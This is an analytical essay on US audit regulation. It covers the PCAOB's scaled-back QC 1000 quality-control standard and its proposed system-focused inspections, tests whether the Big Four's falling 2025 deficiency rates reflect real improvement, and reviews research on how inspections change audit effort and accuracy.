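- Firms with no audits under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a system.
- A firm that finds a deficient audit has to look for the same fault elsewhere only if the fault left, or could have left, the opinion unsupported or wrong.
- When a firm has several safeguards against one risk, it can count the others before it reports a failed safeguard as a deficiency.
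- Each firm can choose its own annual evaluation date, where the original standard fixed September 30.
- The largest firms no longer need an outside check on their self-evaluation.

The outside check would have applied to firms that audit more than 100 issuers. At least one independent person would have had to evaluate the firm's significant judgments and conclusions, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism*. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, reports that a board member objected that the requirement was dropped even for the five largest firms. The objection is strong because a firm under QC 1000 evaluates its own quality control, and these firms could easily afford an outsider. Relieving firms that do no relevant audits, however, does investors almost no harm.

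The SEC approved the amendments on November 2, 2026, and left the starting date unchanged (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). The PCAOB plans to start testing how firms apply the standard as early as 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board to Scrutinize Firms' Uptake of Quality Safeguards*, 2026).

### Inspecting systems first

Logothetis wants to base the whole inspection programme on QC 1000. Inspectors would concentrate on the firm's quality-control system and check individual audits to see whether it works in practice. In May 2026 the PCAOB announced an Inspections Modernization Council to advise on the change. The board chose its 12 unpaid members from more than 100 applicants (Deloitte's *PCAOB Appoints Members of New Inspections Modernization Council* (2026)), and they met in July and August. The board's draft strategic plan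 for 2026 to 2030 includes the new focus, and the board scheduled a vote on the plan for November 19, 2026.

The staff slides for the council are the most detailed account of how this might work, although the board has not adopted them. Staff would first rate each firm's risk, using factors such as restatements, staff turnover, private equity ownership, earlier inspection results and the firm's self-evaluation. The rating would determine how much of the system they tested and how many audits they read.

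| Firm | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected every year | 10–25 audits | 25–60 audits |
| Inspected every three years | 1–5 audits | 1–10 audits |
| Testing of the quality-control system | Small sample, partly relying on the firm's own tests | Larger sample, with no reliance on the firm's tests |

These ranges cover only traditional reviews. Staff would add audits that they chose for risk, and others in which they would test only particular quality controls. Logothetis told the investor group that he did not want to look at fewer audits and might look at more.

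The slides also propose replacing Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a severity scale. The most severe grade would be "audit failure" or, for breaches of the independence rules, "not independent". An audit failure would mean the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion and needed to do more work, even if the accounts were right. Some deficiencies now in Part I.A would drop to "improvement required" because other evidence in the file made a material error unlikely. Quality-control criticisms would stay secret for the first twelve months.

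#### The case for the change

A flaw in a firm's training or staffing can damage hundreds of audits, but inspectors who read 60 files will see only a few of the effects. Logothetis gives the example of Marcum, which took on many audits of SPACs, shell companies that list on an exchange to buy a private business. In 2023 the SEC and the PCAOB alleged that Marcum had grown beyond its capacity, leading to poor supervision, documentation and risk assessment. Inspectors might have foreseen these problems before reading any files by comparing the number of new clients with the number of experienced staff.

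He also compares the PCAOB with the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines. He argues that the FAA judges an airline by checking its maintenance records and internal processes, not by picking 55 planes from a fleet of 1,000. He recalls from 40 years at Ernst & Young that firms work out which clients the PCAOB is likely to inspect and send "an army of people" to review those files. If so, the files that inspectors choose for risk may be better than the firm's other work, which makes a clean result on them weaker evidence that the firm's other audits are sound.

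Some supporters also hope to save money. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member argued that inspecting systems instead of individual audits should let the PCAOB employ fewer inspectors. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) supports the plan as a whole.

#### The case for re-reading audits

Peer review also focused on firms' systems, and Andersen passed it while Enron was collapsing. PCAOB inspectors do not work for the firms they inspect, which removes peer review's worst defect, but partners can still ignore their firm's excellent written policies.

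The airline comparison is weaker than it looks. Plane crashes are obvious, so an airline with poor maintenance soon gets evidence that its system is failing. A firm with poor audits may get no such evidence for years. Most of its clients' accounts are right anyway, so the main way to find out is to read the audit files.

A partner who expects an inspector to read the file also has a personal reason to do the work. Inspectors now read about one in 13 of KPMG's roughly 850 issuer audits. If KPMG were rated a lower-risk firm, they would give between one in 85 and one in 34 a traditional review. Additional selections would narrow the gap, but their number is not in the slides.

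The firm's own assessment would also influence how closely inspectors looked. A firm that graded itself generously could lower its risk rating, and inspectors would then read fewer of its audits and rely more on the firm's own tests. External signs such as restatements and lawsuits would limit this, though they arrive late. The staff asked the council whether independent testing of firms' controls was necessary. Auditors face a similar problem when they decide how far to trust a client's controls, and PCAOB standards require them to do some direct testing of every significant account, however good the controls look.

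Inspectors can check a firm's self-assessment by reviewing randomly selected audits, provided they review enough of them. Suppose a firm claims that at most 5% of its audits are deficient, and inspectors accept the claim if they find no more than one deficient audit in a random sample of ten. A firm with a true rate of 5% will pass 91% of the time, but a firm with a true rate of 20% will still pass 38% of the time. If inspectors review 60 audits and allow up to five deficient ones, the first firm will pass 92% of the time and the second about 1%. The PCAOB picked only 12 of KPMG's audits at random in 2025.

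## What a falling deficiency rate does and does not show

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its best results in years for the four largest audit firms, often called the Big Four. Inspectors had found Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2023 and 2022. Ernst & Young (EY) improved most, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Ho and Flook collected the counts from the inspection reports:

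| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

The Center for Audit Quality concluded that firms were making meaningful progress. It put the decline in deficiencies at the six largest firms at 13%, but the rate fell by about 13 percentage points, and the number of deficient audits halved, from 81 of 312 to 39 of 312. In a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, called the improvement implausible and said he suspected that the regulator had become too lenient with the firms.

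### Could it be luck?

A two-proportion test estimates how often a gap this large would appear if nothing had changed between the two years. It takes four steps:

1. The rates were 50/255 = 19.6% and 20/256 = 7.8%, a gap of 11.8 percentage points.
2. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the common rate would pool both years: 70/511 = 13.7%.
3. With that common rate, the gap between two samples of this size would typically be about √(0.137 × 0.863 × (1/255 + 1/256)) = 0.0304, or 3.0 points. This is the standard error.
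4. The actual gap is 11.8/3.04 = 3.9 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 9,500 tries.

Kramer gives odds of 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four and 1 in 6,000 for EY alone. The figure depends on the version of the test, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

The test overstates the evidence because it treats each audit as independent. Teams at one firm share templates and training, so their mistakes cluster, and the rate varies more from year to year than the formula assumes. If clustering doubled the variance, the gap would still be 2.7 standard errors, which would occur by chance about 1 time in 160. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall fall.

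EY accounts for 15 of the 30 fewer deficient audits. The falling deficiency rate is somewhat better evidence of improvement at the other three firms, which went from 32 deficient audits out of 191 to 17 out of 192. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 50 times.

The test uses only published counts, so it cannot distinguish a change in the audits from a change in the people who judged them.

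### What goes into the published rate

The published rate is roughly the product of three numbers:

published rate = share of inspected audits that are flawed × chance that inspectors notice the flaw × chance that the finding survives to publication

If 20% of inspected audits are flawed, inspectors catch half of those, and 80% of their findings reach the published report, the published deficiency rate is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 8%, or 40% of the flawed audits. The next table starts with invented figures that produce the 2024 rate, then shows several changes that would each produce the 2025 rate.

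| | Flawed | Noticed | Survive | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 2025, better audits | 11% | 80% | 90% | 8% |
| 2025, laxer inspectors | 28% | 32% | 90% | 8% |
| 2025, findings removed | 28% | 80% | 36% | 8% |
| 2025, some of each | 20% | 60% | 67% | 8% |

A different mix of audits would work through the first column.

The formula leaves out mistaken findings against sound audits. If inspectors used to make many of these and now make fewer, the rate would fall because inspections had become more accurate. Still, by this formula, a sceptic who thinks audits were just as bad in 2025 as in 2024 has to explain why inspectors and the board missed or dropped three in five of the flaws they would have published a year earlier.

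### A different mix of audits

The PCAOB cautions in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) that inspection results are not necessarily comparable over time, because the mix of audits and audit areas it inspects often changes.

The mix hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, however. In both years the inspectors chose 48 audits at each of the four firms for risk and 12 at random. The only difference in selection was that the target team picked four Deloitte audits in 2025, one more than the year before (PCAOB, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, 2026). Across the four firms, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 45 of the 192 audits chosen for risk in 2024 and in 19 of 192 in 2025. Among the audits chosen in other ways, the count fell from 5 of 63 to 1 of 64.

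The inspectors also looked at much the same areas in both years. They reviewed revenue in 179 of the four firms' audits in 2024 and in 185 in 2025. The number with a revenue deficiency fell from 20 to 8.

A change in how risky the inspected audits were probably explains little of the fall in the deficiency rate. The 48 risky audits in 2025 could have been less risky than those in 2024, and outsiders cannot check because the PCAOB does not publish its risk scores. But for that to explain a fall of more than half, inspectors would have had to greatly change what they count as a risky audit while still selecting the same number of them.

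### Findings removed on challenge

Kramer thinks some firms successfully challenged findings before the board or the SEC, and his main clue is the dates on the reports.

The previous year's reports on all four firms were dated February 26, 2025. This time the board dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports May 21, 2026, the PricewaterhouseCoopers report June 12 and the EY report July 22. Turnover on the board might explain a general delay, but Kramer argues that it does not explain why new members were ready to approve two reports in May and needed nine more weeks for EY's. A dispute over particular findings would explain the gap. He thinks the board is more likely than the SEC to have removed findings, because the board normally publishes a redacted report during an SEC review, and none appeared.

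He also notes that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm with the latest report and the largest improvement. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC had made clear whether these three officials stayed out of EY's case.

The SEC sometimes changes inspection results. In 2026 the PCAOB updated a published report because of an SEC decision under Rule 140. This shows that firms can win a review, though it doesn't directly affect the Big Four's 2025 results.

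The main evidence against Kramer's theory is that the improvement was visible months before the new chair and two other new members took office in February 2026. On September 25, 2025, acting chair George Botic, who had earlier run the inspections division, told investors that preliminary results for the six largest firms were better than in 2024 (the PCAOB's *From Insights to Impact*). He told Ho (2025) in an interview for *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* that the board could say "with certainty" that it expected deficiency rates to fall again, but not yet by how much.

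EY was more specific. On October 1, 2025, it forecast a deficiency rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). That meant at most six of the 64 audits inspected. The final count was three, down from 18 the year before. If the forecast reflected the findings EY knew about, later deletions account for perhaps three audits of that 15-audit drop.

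EY may have left out findings it expected to defeat, and the inspections were not quite finished. There is also no comparable public forecast for the other three firms' results. But if officials rescued EY in 2026, EY would have had to predict the rescue in 2025, which is hard to believe. If a dispute delayed EY's report, it could have been about a single finding.

### Laxer inspectors

Inspectors might have become more lenient in the field, before anyone drafted a report, even without any influence from the new board. By the summer of 2025, the PCAOB had survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, and its chair, Erica Williams, resigned on July 22, in the middle of the inspection season. Inspectors who expect cuts may press firms less, though nobody has published evidence that they did.

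The PCAOB's enforcement work, which is separate from its inspections, did decline sharply. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 new cases against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58. The PCAOB brought 84% of its 2025 cases before Williams left, 56% of the way through the year. But the leadership decides whether to open a case, whereas inspectors write up findings file by file, so the decline in enforcement is only suggestive evidence about inspections.

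Inspectors were still finding fault elsewhere. They faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). At BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms, about a third of the inspected audits had Part I.A deficiencies. These rates count against a general collapse in inspection standards, but they don't rule out leniency towards the largest and most influential firms, which Kramer suspects.

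Results from other countries give the firms less support. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the 120 files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. Worldwide, regulators reported findings in 35% of inspected audits in 2025 and 34% the year before (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). The Big Four operate in all these places, so a new global audit method that transformed their work should have had some visible effect abroad. However, regulators define findings differently, and each country's firm in a network runs its own audits. The comparison suggests that something changed specifically in the United States, which could be the audits or the inspectors.

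### Better audits

The firms say they improved, and EY gives the most detailed account. Its deficiency rate rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022, when inspectors faulted 25 of 54 audits, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* describes a "major mea culpa" by the firm after its failed plan to split itself up. EY told Ho and Flook that its 2025 result came directly from spending $1 billion on technology and staff. An EY executive gave CFO Dive a similar account and said the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable. EY has an interest in making these claims, which don't link specific changes in its audits to the kinds of deficiency they removed.

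However, EY's rate had been falling for two years before the PCAOB's political troubles began, and large falls within a single year also happened under the old board. BDO's rate fell 26 points, from 86% in 2023 to 60% in 2024, slightly more than EY's 23-point fall a year later. Inspectors review only about 30 BDO audits a year, so its rate is noisier, but a firm with very poor results evidently can improve quickly.

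EY's deficiencies also fell in every category. In 2024 inspectors found 13 EY audits that had not properly tested the controls chosen for testing, and in 2025 they found two. Audits with too little testing of an important account or risk dropped from six to one. Deficiencies might fall this way because a firm had fixed a few shared templates or because its inspectors had become less demanding.

Kramer's strongest statistical point is that the improvement accelerated when it should have levelled off. Extending the trend from 2022 would have given a rate of 17% in 2025, and extending it from 2023 would have given 14%. But he draws the line through three points at most, starting from the worst years of this decade. Ho reports that the Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, and that Deloitte had 2 deficient audits out of 53 in 2020, or 4%. Compared with 2020, a rate of 8% looks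 much less strange. The earlier rise is as ambiguous as the fall, since either the audits got worse after 2020 or the inspectors got stricter.

Kramer also found it odd that the PCAOB released the August reports without any analysis of the improvement, as it had done the year before. The October staff update has since supplied part of that analysis. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

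Most of the fall in EY's deficiency rate probably reflects better work on the audits that inspectors read. For the Big Four as a group, the case for real improvement is reasonable but weaker. Inspectors could easily have become somewhat more lenient, which would have added to the fall, though nobody outside the PCAOB can say by how much.

### Data that would decide

#### Restatements by year

If audits improved, fewer of the accounts audited in 2024 and 2025 should later turn out to be wrong than of those audited in 2021 and 2022. Researchers would need to sort restatements by the year of the accounts being corrected, because companies often announce restatements years later.

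Restatements are mostly independent of how strict inspectors are. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports that one client whose audit was inspected restated its accounts for reasons "unrelated to our review". But restatements are a slow and imprecise test of audit quality. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the Big Four audit 4,000 issuers and 3% of them restate, or 120 a year. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 11 in either direction, so a real fall of a tenth, to 108, would take several years to detect. Lax audits could also keep restatements low by leaving errors undiscovered.

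#### Draft against final findings

Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would measure how many findings survive. Kramer points out that the audit committees of the Big Four's clients can ask their auditors for this information, including the comment forms behind any dropped finding, because the law doesn't stop firms from sharing it with clients. He thinks Congress could obtain it too. The PCAOB could also publish one annual total for all firms, if the confidentiality rules in Sarbanes-Oxley allow it.

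The comparison would settle whether the board or the SEC removed findings. It would reveal nothing about flaws that inspectors never wrote down.

#### Re-inspection by a second team

The PCAOB could measure what its first inspectors missed by mixing files from the 2024 and 2025 inspections and giving them to new inspectors who did not know the earlier results. The new team could apply one standard to both sets, though the year of each audit would be hard to hide. If it found deficiencies in about 20% of the 2024 files and 8% of the 2025 files, the audits had improved. If it found the same share in both years, the published decline came from a change in the first inspectors or the board. With 150 files from each year, a gap as large as the published one would be statistically significant about 85% of the time.

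The overlap between the teams' findings would also give an estimate of the total number of deficient audits, including those both teams missed. Suppose the first team found 12 deficient audits among 60, the second found 10, and 6 were on both lists. The first team caught 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60% of deficient audits. The total would then be about 12/0.6 = 20. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to catch the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

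The PCAOB has a reason to do this soon, because its chair and staff have proposed changing how inspectors choose audits or grade deficiencies. If it makes either change, a comparison between 2025 and later years would not separate the firms' progress from the effect of the new method.

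## Whether inspection changes the audits inspected and the audits that are not

Published deficiency rates depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors, so they cannot show whether inspection improves audits. Researchers instead use records that inspectors do not write, such as audit hours, fees and opinions, and the errors that clients later corrected. Auditors seem to respond to criticism, both on the audits that were inspected and on others. It is less clear whether this makes companies' accounts more accurate.

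### Why a plain comparison misleads

Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so comparing inspected audits with uninspected ones can make inspection look harmful even when it helps. Suppose (the figures are invented) that without inspection 12% of a firm's riskiest clients would restate their accounts, against 4% of its other clients. Inspectors examine only the risky audits, which lowers the restatement rate for those clients from 12% to 9%. A researcher who compared the two groups afterwards would find a rate of 9% among inspected clients and 4% among the rest. Inspection would appear to more than double the risk of restatement, although it had reduced that risk by a quarter for the inspected clients.

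One remedy is to model how inspectors choose engagements. Downey, Boland and Bedard studied work that foreign firms do for the audits of US issuers in *The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*. They estimated which engagements inspectors were likely to select and used this to correct their analysis of which engagements had deficiencies. The correction is limited by how well the researchers know what inspectors look for.

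Difference-in-differences is the other common remedy. It removes any permanent gap between risky and ordinary clients, but not regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a more normal one. For example, a team might normally spend 5,000 hours on a client but manage only 4,600 in a year when it is short of staff, and inspectors find a gap in its evidence. The next year it returns to 5,000 hours, an increase of about 9% that would have happened without the inspection. Likewise, a team that passes may have had an unusually good year and do worse the next.

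### After a finding

The most detailed study of individual engagements is Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018). He used confidential PCAOB data for 2003 to 2013 that identify the clients whose audits the inspectors criticised. For the eight largest firms, he also had the hours each team worked from 2008 to 2013, split by seniority. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), the PCAOB checked his reports for confidential details but could not stop him from publishing unwelcome results.

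When inspectors reported a Part I finding (the equivalent of today's Part I.A deficiency), the audit team's hours on that client rose by 9% the next year, relative to uninspected audits. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years after the finding, restatements by those clients fell.

The increase of a fifth in partners' time is hard to explain if the findings were only gaps in the paperwork, as auditors often say, because junior staff could fill those. Partners may have learned what their team had missed, or they may have feared a second bad result, since the PCAOB considers earlier results when it selects audits.

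Restatements are the better proxy here because an auditor cannot reduce them just by working longer. But they could have fallen for other reasons. Criticised clients were more likely to change auditors, and a new auditor may have caught errors the old one would have missed. Inspectors had also picked many of these clients because they looked risky that year, and some would have become less risky anyway.

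Aobdia found that the effect on the quality of the accounts depended on whether the deficiency was a firmwide problem, with the biggest gains when the firm had also received a Part II criticism. Firms seem to have learned from the criticism, since rewriting a faulty template or training course improves the work of teams that would not have spotted the fault themselves. The threat that the PCAOB would publish the criticism after twelve months may also have helped.

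### After a clean inspection

About 72% of the inspected engagements had no Part I finding. Audit quality on these engagements fell the next year, and hours fell two years later. Aobdia argues that teams relax because passing makes another inspection of the same client less likely the following year. They may also conclude that they have been doing more than the PCAOB requires. Clients rarely pay extra for a better audit, so a firm that finds it is exceeding the requirements can save money by doing less.

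The first reason is a loss of deterrence. The second is that auditors learn from the inspection how little work will pass. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut their hours or let quality slip. This fits both reasons, since clients hire specialists for better work and might notice if it got worse.

Quality dropped in the first year after a clean inspection, but hours fell only later. Regression to the mean could explain the drop in quality, though it explains the drop in hours poorly, because hours should then have fallen in the first year too. The timing is also hard to reconcile with Aobdia's account. If teams did worse work because they spent less time, hours should have fallen before quality or along with it.

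The decline is large enough to matter for the overall effect. If 28% of inspected audits gain 9% in hours, the average gain is 0.28 × 9% = 2.5%. The other 72% would cancel it if their hours eventually fell by 2.5/0.72 = 3.5%. Aobdia still thinks inspection has a positive net effect, partly because the PCAOB inspects only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits at each of the largest firms, which limits the number of teams that can relax. He suggests more random inspections to keep the other teams alert. For this to work, audits that have just passed must remain eligible for selection.

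Firms' own inspections produce a similar pattern. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality* (2022), found that audit teams can often predict which audits their firm will review, and put extra effort into those. The extra effort made a good rating more likely, and it fell back after teams received one. Because the extra work came before anyone had found a fault, it is better evidence of deterrence than a response to criticism would be. The clients' accounts also improved somewhat in the year of the review.

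But an earlier version of the research, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, linked extra effort to better accounts only at firms with effective internal inspections. At other firms, the added hours probably went into excessive documentation.

### More adverse opinions on controls

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox of the University of Southern California needed only public documents for their study of one kind of finding. The auditor of a larger issuer must give an adverse opinion on ICFR if it finds a material weakness. Such opinions became rare after 2005, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their ICFR opinions. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in a draft of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, give these figures for the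 Big Four:

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICFR opinions that were adverse | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| The same, for clients whose accounts were materially wrong and later restated | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Inspected audits with an ICFR deficiency | No rate available | 3.8% | 32.7% |

The recovery after 2010 might reflect inspection, but it might also mean that companies' controls got worse. In the published version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) therefore tested whether audit firms that received more criticism in an inspection report gave more adverse opinions before their next report came out. They measured criticism as the share of inspected audits with an ICFR deficiency. This is in effect a difference-in-differences design based on how much criticism a firm received instead of whether it was inspected. Criticism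 varied widely between firms. Grant Thornton's rate of ICFR deficiencies rose from 2.6% in 2010 to 48.4% in 2013, while McGladrey's rose only from 5.6% to 9.3%.

The draft covers 13,933 opinions on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) for financial years 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. They came from eight firms inspected annually and 94 inspected every three years. When the deficiency rate rose from 2.7% (the 10th percentile) to 38.5% (the 90th), the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. A firm with 700 clients that need an ICFR opinion would therefore issue about 36 adverse opinions instead of 14.

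Criticism of ICFR work led to more adverse opinions, but a high rate of other deficiencies did not. It is therefore unlikely that harsh reports simply made firms more cautious in general. The result is consistent with firms learning from the specific faults inspectors found. It is also consistent with deterrence, since auditors who knew that inspectors were concentrating on ICFR had good reason to be careful there.

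The timing doesn't separate the two mechanisms either. Firms hear about most findings during the inspection, months before the report. When DeFond and Lennox counted from the end of the inspection instead of the date of the report, the effect was slightly weaker overall and not statistically significant among the small firms. They suggest that firms needed time to change their procedures or waited for the report before acting.

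Comparing firms by how often they are inspected doesn't help much in separating the effect of learning from that of enforcement. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* points out that firms inspected every three years have fewer chances to learn and less exposure to enforcement. Any difference between them and annually inspected firms could come from either.

#### Whether the opinions were deserved

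An audit firm could satisfy inspectors by issuing more adverse opinions on internal controls without testing the controls any better. DeFond and Lennox checked for this by looking at companies whose accounts for the same year turned out to be materially wrong. They reasoned that a material error can get into the accounts only if the controls have a material weakness, so these companies should have received an adverse opinion.

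An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. A firm has 1,000 clients, 100 of which have materially wrong accounts. It gives 20 adverse opinions, five of them (25%) to companies with wrong accounts. After a harsh inspection report, it gives 30 more. If it picks these at random, about three will go to companies with wrong accounts, and the share of all adverse opinions that went to such companies will drop to 8 in 50, or 16%. If the auditors choose as well as before, the share will stay near 25%.

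DeFond and Lennox found that companies with misstated accounts received more adverse opinions after critical reports, and that the link between misstatements and adverse opinions did not weaken significantly. So the auditors were probably not giving adverse opinions indiscriminately. But the averages in the draft imply that only about 95 of the 409 adverse opinions went to companies that later restated, a small number for detecting a modest loss of accuracy. The other 314 may also have been right, since a weak control does not produce an error every year, but the test can't confirm that.

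Restatements may also follow adverse opinions because an auditor who reports a weakness will probably look harder at that client, and so may uncover an error that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The link would then appear even if auditors had given adverse opinions to the wrong clients.

On the same averages, about 1,320 of the opinions were on accounts that the company later restated, and roughly 93% of those opinions were clean, giving no warning of the misstatement.

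DeFond and Lennox also tested whether firms gave adverse opinions to get an easier inspection next time. Firms that had given more adverse opinions did not receive better inspection results afterwards, and the PCAOB has said that it ignores the type of ICFR opinion when it chooses audits to inspect.

#### Fees and what else could explain the result

Audit fees rose after inspection reports with more ICFR deficiencies, as one would expect if the firms did extra testing and clients paid for it. The rise was statistically significant only at the annually inspected firms. DeFond and Lennox suggest that clients of small firms care less about assurance and refused to pay more. Fees are weaker evidence than audit opinions because a higher fee may only reflect risk.

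Worsening controls at a firm's clients could produce the main result even if inspections had no effect. The firm's audits would become harder, so inspectors would find more deficiencies, and its auditors would also find more weaknesses in clients' controls. Comparing each firm with itself over time doesn't solve this, because the change happens within the firm. DeFond and Lennox control for clients' losses, growth, mergers and earlier ICFR opinions, which should remove some of the problem.

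The effective sample is also smaller than the number of opinions suggests. The eight annually inspected firms account for 94% of the opinions but received only 32 of the inspection reports used in the study. According to the draft, the conclusions hold after correcting for correlation among opinions from the same firm, but such corrections are unreliable with so few large firms.

Still, auditors responded specifically to ICFR criticism and there was no sign of gaming, so this is fairly strong evidence that inspection led them to report weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. DeFond and Lennox leave open whether the extra warnings were worth the higher fees.

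### Less accurate loan-loss estimates

DeFond and Lennox acknowledge in their 2017 paper that earlier research had found little sign of improvement in US audits. Some of those null results are weak evidence about the effect of inspection. For example, Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang studied small firms and found no link between criticism of going-concern work and later going-concern opinions. But DeFond and Lennox found such criticism in only five of 650 engagements in the inspection reports from those years, far too few to measure an effect.

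Stuber and Hogan (2021) present a more serious challenge in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* They studied the allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. This is a good test of accuracy because the estimate can eventually be compared with the actual losses. When inspectors had more findings about these allowances, the estimates in public companies' audited accounts became less accurate and more conservative, meaning that banks set aside too much.

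For instance (with invented figures), a bank that will lose $10 million on its loans might set aside $9 million before the criticism and $14 million after it. The error grows from $1 million to $4 million, and the bank reports $5 million less profit that year. Some bank supervisors might prefer the larger allowance. But the PCAOB wants estimates to be accurate and unbiased, and an excessive allowance lets managers raise profits in a later year by releasing the excess.

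Stuber and Hogan found no such response in audits of private companies, which the PCAOB doesn't inspect. If auditors had learned a better way to check allowances, they should have used it on private clients too. The result looks more like deterrence than learning, and Stuber and Hogan suggest that firms were managing the risk of a bad inspection, possibly at the expense of audit quality. Auditors can be blamed for accepting too low an allowance when a bank runs into trouble, but they are rarely criticized for accepting one that proves too high.

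The economic cycle might also explain the pattern. If findings were most common after a wave of bad loans, allowances would look excessive once borrowers recovered, whatever the inspectors did. This is less likely because the private companies went through the same cycle, although they may have lent to different customers.

Ege, Nicoletti and Stuber (2025) report in *Auditor Scrutiny of Loan Loss Estimates and Bank Lending* that inspection findings about loan loss allowances were associated with larger allowances for homogeneous loans, such as residential mortgages and consumer loans, but not for heterogeneous loans, which differ more from one another. A bank can estimate losses on thousands of similar mortgages with one formula, so an auditor can check the inputs and press for higher ones.

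*Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, by Dee, Gunny and Strawser, found a similar result for investments. It used share prices to infer how much investors trusted the reported values. After more criticism of fair-value audits, trust rose for "level 2" assets, which companies value from observable market data, but not for "level 3" assets, whose values depend on the company's own assumptions. The measure does not show whether the values were right.

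Inspection therefore seems to work best where auditors skipped a test they could have performed. It may do little good, or even some harm, where the answer depends on judgment. This fits DeFond and Lennox's result, since the effect they found came mainly from criticism that a firm had not properly tested the controls over particular accounts.

### How far the effects spread

Because inspectors read only a small fraction of audits, spillover to other audits could easily matter more than the direct effect. If inspectors read 50 of a firm's audits, find deficiencies in 14, and hours on those 14 rise by 9%, the added work equals about 1.3 average audits (14 × 0.09). If each finding also raised hours by 1% on 20 other audits (an invented figure), the spillover would add another 2.8 average audits of work (14 × 20 × 0.01).

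#### Within a partner's clients and an office

Aobdia found that auditors worked longer on uninspected engagements when the same partner, or another engagement in the same office, had received a Part I finding. Partners may have learned something they could apply to every client, such as how to check a client's spreadsheet, or they may have feared that inspectors would come back for their other files. An office that was short of staff in the year of the finding would also show this pattern once it hired more people. The result uses hours as its only proxy for audit quality, so it doesn't establish that the uninspected audits got better.

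#### Within a firm

DeFond and Lennox's results are better evidence of spillover, because adverse opinions are closer to an audit's purpose. Each of the Big Four signed about 740 of the sample's ICFR opinions a year, and inspectors read on average 58 of its audits, or at most 8% of that number. If the rise from 2.0% to 5.2% had come only from inspected clients, their chance of an adverse opinion would have had to rise by 3.2/0.08 = 40 percentage points. Most of the change must have been in audits that inspectors did not read.

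Stuber and Hogan's results for private companies suggest that spillover within a firm may not extend to audits outside the PCAOB's authority. The two results are compatible if firms change their methods mainly for audits that inspectors might read.

#### Across firms

Auditors can also learn from criticism of their competitors, or take it as a warning. The PCAOB published a report on ICFR deficiencies at the large firms in December 2012 and guidance for all auditors in October 2013. Between 2010 and 2013, adverse opinions became more common both at the Big Four and at the other annually inspected firms, where they rose from 2.3% to 3.7%. Some of this increase may be spillover between firms, but worsening controls across the economy would produce the same pattern. Because DeFond and Lennox's method removes any change common to all firms, their study understates the effect of inspection if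 firms did learn from criticism of their rivals.

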